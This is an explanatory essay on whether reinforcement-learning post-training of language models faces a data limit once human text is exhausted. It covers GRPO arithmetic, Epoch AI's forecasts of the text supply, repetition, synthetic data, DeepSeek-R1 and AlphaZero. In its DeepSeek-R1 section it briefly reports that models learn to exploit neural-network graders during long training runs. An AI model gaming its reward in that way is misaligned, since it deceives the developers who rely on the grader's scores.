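# Whether post-training runs out of data once pre-training text is exhausted

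## What counts as training data before and after pre-training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first go through pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it written by humans. Post-training is all later training. Developers show the model demonstrations of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

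Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by putting more text and compute into pre-training. Human text is finite, and people in the field began to speak of a data wall, a point past which more compute brings little improvement because developers cannot get useful new training data at an acceptable price. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, such as maths problems and programming exercises. Some argue that this stage has no comparable limit because people can always define more tasks. Whether they are right depends on what a task contributes to training, which is quite different from what a page of text contributes.

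The two kinds of data also come in very different amounts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the development of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training of the reasoning model used about 2.3 million demonstrations, 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Prompts and tokens are different units, so the ratio between them means little without considering what the model learns from each.

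### Every token is a target

During pre-training, a model given "The" from the sentence "The Seine flows through Paris" assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The correct answer is the next token in the text, "Seine". The model then receives "The Seine" and predicts again, and so on to the end. If the model gave the correct token a probability q, the loss at that position is −ln q, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to increase q. A text of a thousand tokens therefore provides about a thousand targets without anyone having to write questions or mark answers.

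The correction is strongest when the model gives the actual next token a low probability, q. The loss is about 6.9 at q = 0.001, 0.7 at q = 0.5, and 0.01 at q = 0.99. Text stops being useful when the model already predicts it well. A random telephone number is also useless, even though it produces a large loss, because it contains nothing worth learning. Training on demonstrations works the same way, with a target at every token of the demonstrated answer.

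### One step of reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check can score the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt that sets an objective, plus a grader that determines whether the model met it. The environment is the setting in which the model acts. In one of their examples, the environment is a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests. In another, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates on a replica of the Airbnb website. A maths problem needs a grader but usually no environment.

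In a training step on one task, the model makes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. The grader gives each rollout a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group average and adjusts the weights to make the tokens of better-than-average rollouts more probable and those of worse-than-average rollouts less probable.

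This comparison within a group comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard algorithm used a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate how well an attempt ought to turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 maths questions with 64 attempts at each, so a single pass would produce about nine million attempts. The model learns from tokens it generated itself, and the developer has to supply only the questions and a way to mark the attempts.

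The quantity that drives the update is the advantage of each rollout. If k of the G rollouts succeed, the group's mean reward is k/G, and the advantage of rollout i with reward r_i is

A_i = r_i − k/G.

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1, where subtracting the mean alone would give +0.5 and −0.5. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a variant that omits the division because dividing by a very small number can make training unstable on very easy and very hard prompts.

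If all eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight fail, because the mean is then 0. In both cases the developer uses compute on eight rollouts, but the task contributes nothing to the update.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how the size of the update depends on the split. Write s₊ for the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the successful rollouts more probable, and s₋ for the same thing for the failed ones. Averaging the advantages times these directions gives, for the version without division,

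update = [k(G − k)/G²] × (s₊ − s₋).

With eight rollouts, the factor in square brackets is 0.25 when four succeed, about 0.11 when one succeeds, and zero when none or all succeed.

Pre-training corrects a model most strongly when the model gives the right continuation a tiny probability, whereas RLVR usually provides no correction in that case, because none of the rollouts contains the right answer for the grader to reward. A pass or fail grade also carries at most one bit of information, though the rollout may run to many thousands of tokens.

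### The chance that a task teaches anything

Let p be the model's pass rate on a task, the share of its rollouts that succeed. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that the chance of a mixed group peaks at p = 1/2 and is roughly G times p when p is close to zero. For p = 0.02 and eight rollouts, 0.98^8 is about 0.85 and 0.02^8 is negligible, so the chance is about 15%. The last column below is the group size divided by this chance, which gives the average number of rollouts needed to get one mixed group.

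| Pass rate | Group size | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts per mixed group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 8 | 15% | 54 |
| 0.02 | 64 | 73% | 88 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 8% | 104 |

Larger groups make a hard task more likely to affect the model, but they don't reduce the average number of rollouts needed per success, which is 50 at a pass rate of 2%.

The three pass rates could all belong to one task during a single training run. The model starts by solving it once in fifty attempts, then solves it half the time, and eventually solves it nearly always, though the task itself hasn't changed. A stronger model would have started at the bottom row. The number of tasks a developer owns is therefore of little use without specifying the model. A more useful count is the number of informative tasks, which are those a given model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

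The uninformative share is large on real problem sets. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with records of how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal in a given step, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. They count 11.2% of the problems as yielding no signal at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

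The share also shifts as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a run on 17,000 maths problems, with 16 rollouts each, in which the proportion of problems with only correct rollouts kept rising. The researchers discarded groups whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed groups. When they added this step to their other changes, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 42 to 50. The filter keeps uniform groups from diluting the updates, but it doesn't replace the problems that the model now always solves.

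Developers therefore choose tasks partly by how often the model solves them. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task the model never solves may be impossible because of a mistake in its construction. One suggestion was to drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula alone doesn't explain that threshold, because a group of eight rollouts at a 70% pass rate still contains both successes and failures 94% of the time. The more likely reason is that the same compute improves the model more when spent on harder tasks.

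This follows from scoring only the outcome and comparing rollouts only within their group, so it doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning, and researchers have found several ways to relax one or the other. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder prompts more rollouts, which recovers some signal but takes more compute. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints, so that the first begins to succeed on problems where it had always failed. *RLVP* (2026) also scores the steps a model takes, with a bonus for running the tests and a penalty for a destructive command, so rollouts that all fail can still differ in reward. For groups in which every rollout succeeds, *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial failures to the comparison, though it reports that a larger advantage does not bring better performance. These methods get more training out of a set of tasks, but they need extra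 compute, a reference solution to base hints on, or a more elaborate grader.

### Kinds of shortage, and what they cost

"Running out of data" can mean a lack of quantity, quality or coverage. This distinction comes from *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, which credits it to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity is a lack of further examples of a familiar kind, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.

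When quality is scarce, examples exist but are not good or hard enough for the model being trained. A million new arithmetic problems would teach a model almost nothing if it could already solve 99% of them. Demonstrations can also stop helping. Ettinger and colleagues found that, after they had trained their model on one large set of demonstrations, further training on reasoning written by another model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. Qwen3 32B's answers helped only when the team paired them with much poorer answers from a far smaller model and trained on the contrast.

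Coverage concerns skills that are missing from the data altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. Here the two stages of training depend on each other. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The starting model had received extra pre-training on Q and still solved none of the test problems. After ordinary RLVR on 542 training problems, it wrote valid Q code 89% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the test problems. The researchers then repeated the training on the same problems, but put two worked examples before some of the prompts, starting with half of them and falling to none by the end. The model then solved 26.3% of the test problems, without any examples at test time. In the first run it had known too little Q to stumble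 on solutions, and a bank of 50 examples supplied much of what was missing. The experiment used one small model, and the graders gave partial credit, so the all-or-nothing arithmetic above applies only loosely. Still, a gap in pre-training text can evidently leave post-training with tasks that teach the model very little.

A data shortage can be an absolute limit, where no payment brings more useful data, or a rising price, where developers can still get more but each further improvement costs more than the last. Existing human text is fairly close to an absolute limit because nobody can buy more of it than people have written, though effort can still extend the supply. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, turned academic PDFs into more than 22 million long documents for training. The number of tasks has no such obvious limit, but tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each to write, according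 to the interviews by Barber and Denain, and rollouts on tasks that are too hard or too easy use up compute, as the table shows. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) guessed that the number of useful environments was then limiting the scaling of reinforcement learning, called this a type of data constraint, and expected companies to overcome it fairly soon.

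One can therefore always define a new task, so there is no absolute limit on the number of tasks. But the new tasks may be too easy for the next model, may not cover skills that no grader can yet score, or may cost too much to produce. Whether post-training runs out of useful data depends on whether developers can keep producing tasks that are informative for each stronger model, in the skills they want it to have, for less than the improvement is worth.

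## 2022 to 2024: forecasts of when public text runs out

When developers will run out of human text depends on how much usable text exists and how fast they increase the amount they train on. In November 2022, Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022), which projected both and estimated when training sets would become as large as the stock of text.

In October 2022, the largest training sets held about two trillion words, and their size had been doubling roughly every 16 months. One projection continued that trend, and the other started from forecasts of computing power. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more, and the compute-optimal choice is the one that produces the best model. Under that choice, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times as much compute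 requires ten times as much text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of high-quality text separately from the supply of all text. Their high-quality category was for text that had already passed some test of usefulness, and it included books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and web pages that readers had voted up. They estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these make up 30 to 50% of a good training set, and arrived at a total of about nine trillion high-quality words, growing by 4 or 5% a year. They estimated that there were between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words of text of any quality.

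Training sets that grow by more than 50% a year would soon exhaust a stock of text that grows by 5%. The group's summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives a median date of mid-2024 for running out of high-quality text under the first projection and early 2024 under the second. Low-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050. The group called its assumptions unrealistic because they ruled out any major improvement in data efficiency. In a poll, Epoch staff gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

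This forecast was fairly accurate about demand. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words at the usual rate of 0.8 words per token, so training sets passed nine trillion words at about the predicted time. Developers continued to expand their training sets because the stock of text was much larger than estimated.

### The revision of June 2024

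In the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

Two findings from 2023 explain most of the change. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections of books and papers. The web is far larger than those collections, so this raised the estimate about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. Together, these factors raise the old estimate of roughly ten trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion.

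The new estimate started from the web itself. Villalobos and colleagues picked words of different frequencies, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and inferred the size of Google's index from how common the words are in ordinary web text. The median answer was 250 billion pages, though the range ran from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They put the text of the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, of which 10 to 40% would be good enough to train on. The calculation is then

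effective stock = raw text × usable share × gain from repetition.

A usable share of 20% and a threefold gain from repetition, both within the group's ranges, give 510 × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens. Only about 100 trillion tokens in this "stock" are distinct, and the rest come from repeated passes over the same text.

To turn a stock into a date, let D₀ be the size of the largest training set today, g its yearly growth factor and S the stock. The two meet after

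t = ln(S/D₀) / ln(g) years.

Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times larger. If training sets grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, as the paper estimates, they will reach the size of that stock in ln(20)/ln(2.4) ≈ 3.4 years, in the autumn of 2027. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Stock (trillion tokens) | Growth per year | Years from April 2024 | Date reached |
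| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.4× | 2.2 | mid-2026 |
| 300 | 2.4× | 3.4 | autumn 2027 |
| 1,000 | 2.4× | 4.8 | early 2029 |
| 300 | 3.7× | 2.3 | summer 2026 |

The paper's own median is 2028, partly because its projected stock for that year is closer to 400 trillion tokens. A tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years. Changing the annual growth factor from 2.4 to 3.7, the figure on Epoch AI's page about dataset sizes, moves it by more than a year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on developers' demand for text continuing to grow at the same rate.

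They may also want more text than is compute-optimal. Users' requests cost less to serve with a smaller model, so developers often train a smaller model for longer, which the forecasters call overtraining. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the developer uses r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r and

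D = √(rC/6).

Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training at five times that ratio, or fivefold overtraining, uses √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text for the same compute. If text use grows 2.4 times a year, public text then runs out a little under a year sooner. At a hundred times the ratio, training uses ten times as much text, and public text runs out 2.6 years sooner. These estimates fit the dates in the 2024 forecast, which are 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for a hundredfold. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained about tenfold.

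Progress would continue for a time after the stock ran out. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could hold the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens and keep enlarging the model, with gains equivalent to up to about a hundredfold more compute before they levelled off.

### "Peak data"

By the end of 2024, some prominent people were saying the limit had already been reached. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, spoke at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on December 13, 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He said that pre-training as people knew it would end, and in the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* he adds that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more". His reason was that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet,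 and he compared data to a fossil fuel.

Sutskever's argument was about growth rates, and he gave no measurement of the stock of text. Epoch's work supports part of it, since the size of Google's index had fluctuated around a stable average for a decade. But most of the text could still be unused even if the supply has stopped growing. The Decoder suggested that he was probably thinking of the knowledge models can extract from text, which copying files doesn't increase. If so, he may well be right, though the claim is much harder to check.

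Elon Musk went further in an interview with Mark Penn streamed in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024. In a longer quotation in Nairametrics (2025), he includes the entire internet, every book ever written and all interesting videos. Neither quotation includes figures. Taken literally, his claim was almost certainly false. The largest text training set that Epoch lists for 2024, used for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, has 18 trillion tokens, which is less than 4% of the estimated text of the indexed web and between 9 and 35% of the part good enough to train on.

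### The supply in late 2026

Judging by what developers publish, they still hadn't exhausted public text by late 2026, but its supply had become a constraint. Epoch AI lists training sets of 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have taken Llama 3's training set to exactly 36 trillion tokens after one year. By a year after those releases, the disclosed figures had stopped rising. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, while the trend would have reached about 100 trillion by mid-2026. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports only 15.5 trillion tokens and *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion, with about 70% of Motif 3's tokens coming from existing data collections named Nemotron.

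Epoch's table lists 150 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day. With a gap that wide, the figures look more like estimates from compute than reported sizes, so the larger one is weak evidence that anyone has trained on that much text.

The developers who publish these numbers also don't have the most compute. Training Qwen3 took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, while Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. Using all of that compute for pre-training would require about 41 trillion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio, or about 91 trillion with fivefold overtraining. The 2024 forecast predicted that training would not use the whole stock of public text until it reached 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4.

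A need for 41 trillion tokens is well within the supply if the usable web holds 204 trillion distinct tokens (40% of 510 trillion), but close to the limit if it holds 51 trillion (10%). *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states that frontier compute already exceeds the supply of unique high-quality internet text. This is true under strict filtering and heavy overtraining, so it does not contradict Epoch outright. The ten entries added to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* between mid-September and November 18, 2026 contain no newer figure that would settle the matter, and researchers that autumn were still citing the 2024 paper.

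The flat numbers since 2025 aren't enough to show that text is scarce, because developers may have found that the next trillion tokens of lower-quality text improve a model less than the same money spent on post-training. Both explanations have much the same implication for a data wall, though, since in either case more text is available but no longer worth its cost.

### Going over the same text again

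Much of the 2024 estimate rests on repetition, and newer experiments allow a check on it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on U distinct tokens for R passes, so that each saw D = RU tokens in total. They then asked how much fresh text, U_eq, would have produced an equally good model in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

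which is 1 if repeats are as good as new text and 0 if they are worthless. On a second pass, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats fell to a half after four to five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter it took about ten.

Suppose a developer trains on 100 trillion usable tokens five times, and repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones. The 400 trillion repeated tokens count as 200 trillion, so the effective total is 300 trillion, which is Epoch's central estimate. Training still takes as much compute as 500 trillion new tokens would. Ten passes at half value would make the effective total 5.5 times the original text, so the factor of two to five that Epoch assumed in 2024 looks about right.

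It is less clear that the factor holds for very large models. Chai and Xiong found that the damage from repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh text, grows roughly in proportion to

z = (R − 1) × N/U.

Doubling the model on a fixed body of text therefore carries the same penalty as doubling the number of extra passes. Among models trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion. If distinct text grows along with the model, the best number barely changes, but a developer who has used all the available text can't add more. Past the optimum, both a larger model and further passes made the results worse.

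These results come from models thousands of times smaller than the largest in use, all trained with one recipe. Other recipes get more out of the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites work in which strong regularisation (penalties that keep a model from memorising its training text) and combining several models kept improving results well after ordinary training had begun to overfit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the number of examples per update also matters, but that the best settings can require so many sequential updates that training takes impractically long. *Continually self-improving AI* gives some reassurance at a larger scale, since a model trained twice on 200 billion tokens did almost as well as one trained once on 400 billion.

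### Private text and synthetic text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of non-public text. Together with a generous estimate for the public web, this makes about three quadrillion. This larger supply would delay the date when text runs out by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. The group also doubted that developers could use most of the non-public text. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and competing companies each hold only part of the text.

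Paying people to write more is impractical at this scale. The group calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The main objection to training on such text is model collapse, which Villalobos and colleagues illustrate with work by Shumailov and colleagues (2023). If each model trains on the output of the previous one, the text becomes more uniform and less like what people write. Rare things disappear first. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents a model generates, on average, a sample of 10,000 documents will omit it about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. The next model then starts from a narrower set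 of facts and loses more.

The usual reply is that developers can keep training each new model on human documents as well, so that the rare facts return in each round and the losses don't build up in the same way. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which such mixing helped, though they say it reduces the problem only "to some extent". It is also unclear how much the synthetic text adds, since a model trained on a mixture can avoid collapse and still learn little more than it would have from the human text alone.

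The evidence that synthetic data helps was strongest where a computer can check the output. AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data, and AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. In such cases a proof checker or the rules of the game supply information the model didn't have, and developers can discard wrong output before training. Ordinary prose has no such check. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the limit, but they couldn't say whether the successes in mathematics, programming and games would carry over to text that is harder to verify.

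## Late 2024 to mid-2025: the argument that tasks can be defined without limit

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 51%. In simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, o1 ranked above 89% of human competitors, compared with 11% for GPT-4o.

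The AIME score kept rising as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning. The compute axis of its graph is logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, but did not say what they were. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. If that is right, OpenAI made large advances during that time without more pre-training text.

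It is less clear how much human material o1 itself required, because OpenAI did not describe the training tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* pointed out that o1 still relied on a fixed set of pre-training data, to which OpenAI could add reasoning that the model generated. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects in mid-2025, said that OpenAI spent a long time carefully selecting the first examples of reasoning.

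### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published much of what OpenAI had kept private. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the demonstrations that usually come first. Each GRPO step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. A rollout earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. For maths, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it ran a set of tests. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as graders for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

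Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its reasoning and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no demonstrations of doing so.

R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English and was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand demonstrations, most of them correct solutions by R1-Zero that people and another model had rewritten to be more readable. It then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, followed by training on a second set of demonstrations, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts at about 800,000. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The table gives scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each of its four stages. AlpacaEval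 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1: first demonstrations | R1: reasoning tasks | R1: more demonstrations | R1: final stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
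| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The automatically graded questions numbered about 80,000, with 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The maths questions averaged 122 tokens, so they totalled about three million tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training.

R1-Zero therefore improved greatly without new human text to imitate, but its training still used human work. Many of the questions came from exams and programming contests, so people had already written the problems and worked out the answers. Pre-training mattered too. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the large amount of maths and code in the pre-training text with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen.

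### The argument in its strongest form

The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), concludes that better reasoning depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation. The claim that post-training has no data limit extends this conclusion only slightly.

People have to write the text for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning they supply only tasks and graders, which they can keep producing for as long as they like. A grader can mark an answer correct even if no person has written it, so human ability doesn't limit what a model can learn. Better models can also attempt harder tasks, so new tasks become useful as old ones stop being useful. If all this holds, developers can turn compute into training data, and data is no longer a separate constraint.

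Several people made parts of this argument in 2025. Guo and colleagues saw "immense potential for solving any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however hard the task is for humans. Patel and AJ (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning can improve anything that can be measured, though they also described many practical obstacles.

The most general statement of this argument came in April 2025 from David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong system in maths, programming and science. They think any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will also fall behind as the system improves. They propose that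 systems learn from experience, meaning the results of their own actions, because this data improves as the system does. They expect experience eventually to "dwarf the scale of human data".

Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trying steps and testing them with a proof checker. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

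Silver and Sutton would base rewards outside mathematics on measurements of the world, such as profit, exam results, energy use and heart rate, and they see "no shortage of grounded signals". For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's occasional feedback would correct the combination if the results were bad, so a little human data would support a great deal of learning.

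This argument makes a good case that there is plenty to measure, but measurements aren't necessarily useful training data. GRPO learns by comparing many attempts at the same task, and a system that gives fitness advice can't try 16 different plans on the same person over the same year. It could compare different users instead, but they differ in many ways besides the advice they get, and the results still take months to arrive. These problems don't rule out the broader proposal, because other algorithms can learn from a single stream of experience, but they do mean that R1's success on short maths problems gives it only weak support.

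### AlphaZero and the advantages of Go

The best precedent for learning without human data is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, starting with random play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. The rules of the game determine who won. Training then moves the network's estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favored. The updated network plays the next games. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, the network keeps getting better examples to learn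 from.

DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play AlphaZero's training games and 64 to train on them, so most of the hardware was used to produce data. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It had discovered the 12 most common human openings for itself.

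Go and chess meet every condition the no-limit argument requires. Generating a new game takes only compute, and the rules determine the winner without error. The network plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate and its chance of winning stays roughly even, which is the most informative pass rate. The network also trains on the same game DeepMind wanted it to win, so its skill doesn't have to transfer to other tasks.

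Silver and colleagues mention further features that make Go convenient for a neural network. The same rules apply everywhere on the board, every move places a stone, and the outcome is a win or a loss. Chess is less convenient partly because strong players draw so often. Two perfect players would finish every game with the same result and learn nothing from it, as already happens with competent players of noughts and crosses. In principle, then, players can reach a point where self-play teaches them nothing more, but in Go and chess that point is very far away.

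A maths problem has no opponent, and its difficulty stays the same as the model improves. Researchers later tried to recreate the advantage of an improving opponent by having language models set tasks for each other, with results in 2025 and 2026. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They expect language models to make this possible because they already handle a wide range of tasks. Silver has since taken the more radical route at a company called Ineffable Intelligence, which uses neither pre-training nor human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors.

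### Four premises

For language models, the argument depends on four premises, each of which could turn out to be false.

- **Developers can produce tasks at will.** This would be false if a developer with plenty of money could not get more tasks in a skill it wanted to train.
- **Graders can check the results cheaply and correctly.** Evidence against this would be scores that rise while experts who examine the work find it no better, or grading that costs more than the improvement is worth.
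- **Tasks stay informative as the model improves.** This would fail if developers tried to write harder tasks for each new model and a shrinking share of them fell between always solved and never solved.
- **What the model learns transfers to work that matters.** The evidence against this would be a model that keeps improving on its training tasks while people who use it for other work notice no difference.

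Discussions of the no-limit argument often focus on whether people can produce more tasks. SemiAnalysis doubts that they can in practice, because reinforcement learning has no ready-made equivalent of the internet and developers must build most tasks from scratch. But even an unlimited supply of tasks would not be enough, as simple addition shows.

The nine billion ten-digit numbers form about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs to add, and a short program can generate any pair and check the sum perfectly with almost no compute. A model that is still learning to add would benefit from some of these tasks. Once it adds correctly 99.9% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a failure it can learn from, so the developer needs about 1,000 rollouts to get one such group. When the model stops making mistakes, none of the remaining pairs are useful for training. Longer numbers would make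 the tasks harder again for a while, but the model would still only be learning to add.

Training on DeepSeek's 80,000 questions improved R1-Zero far more than training on 10²⁰ arithmetic problems could have. The useful supply of tasks depends on how many different things a particular model can learn from them, and a generator can produce endless variations without increasing that number.

As an example of how selective developers have to be, Patel and AJ cite Alibaba, which used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers in one stage of training its Qwen model. The questions had to be new to the training, cover a wide range of subjects and be as hard as the model could handle. Finding such questions takes extensive filtering and many trial rollouts, so even a small set can require a lot of compute.

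### Why checking is often easier than solving

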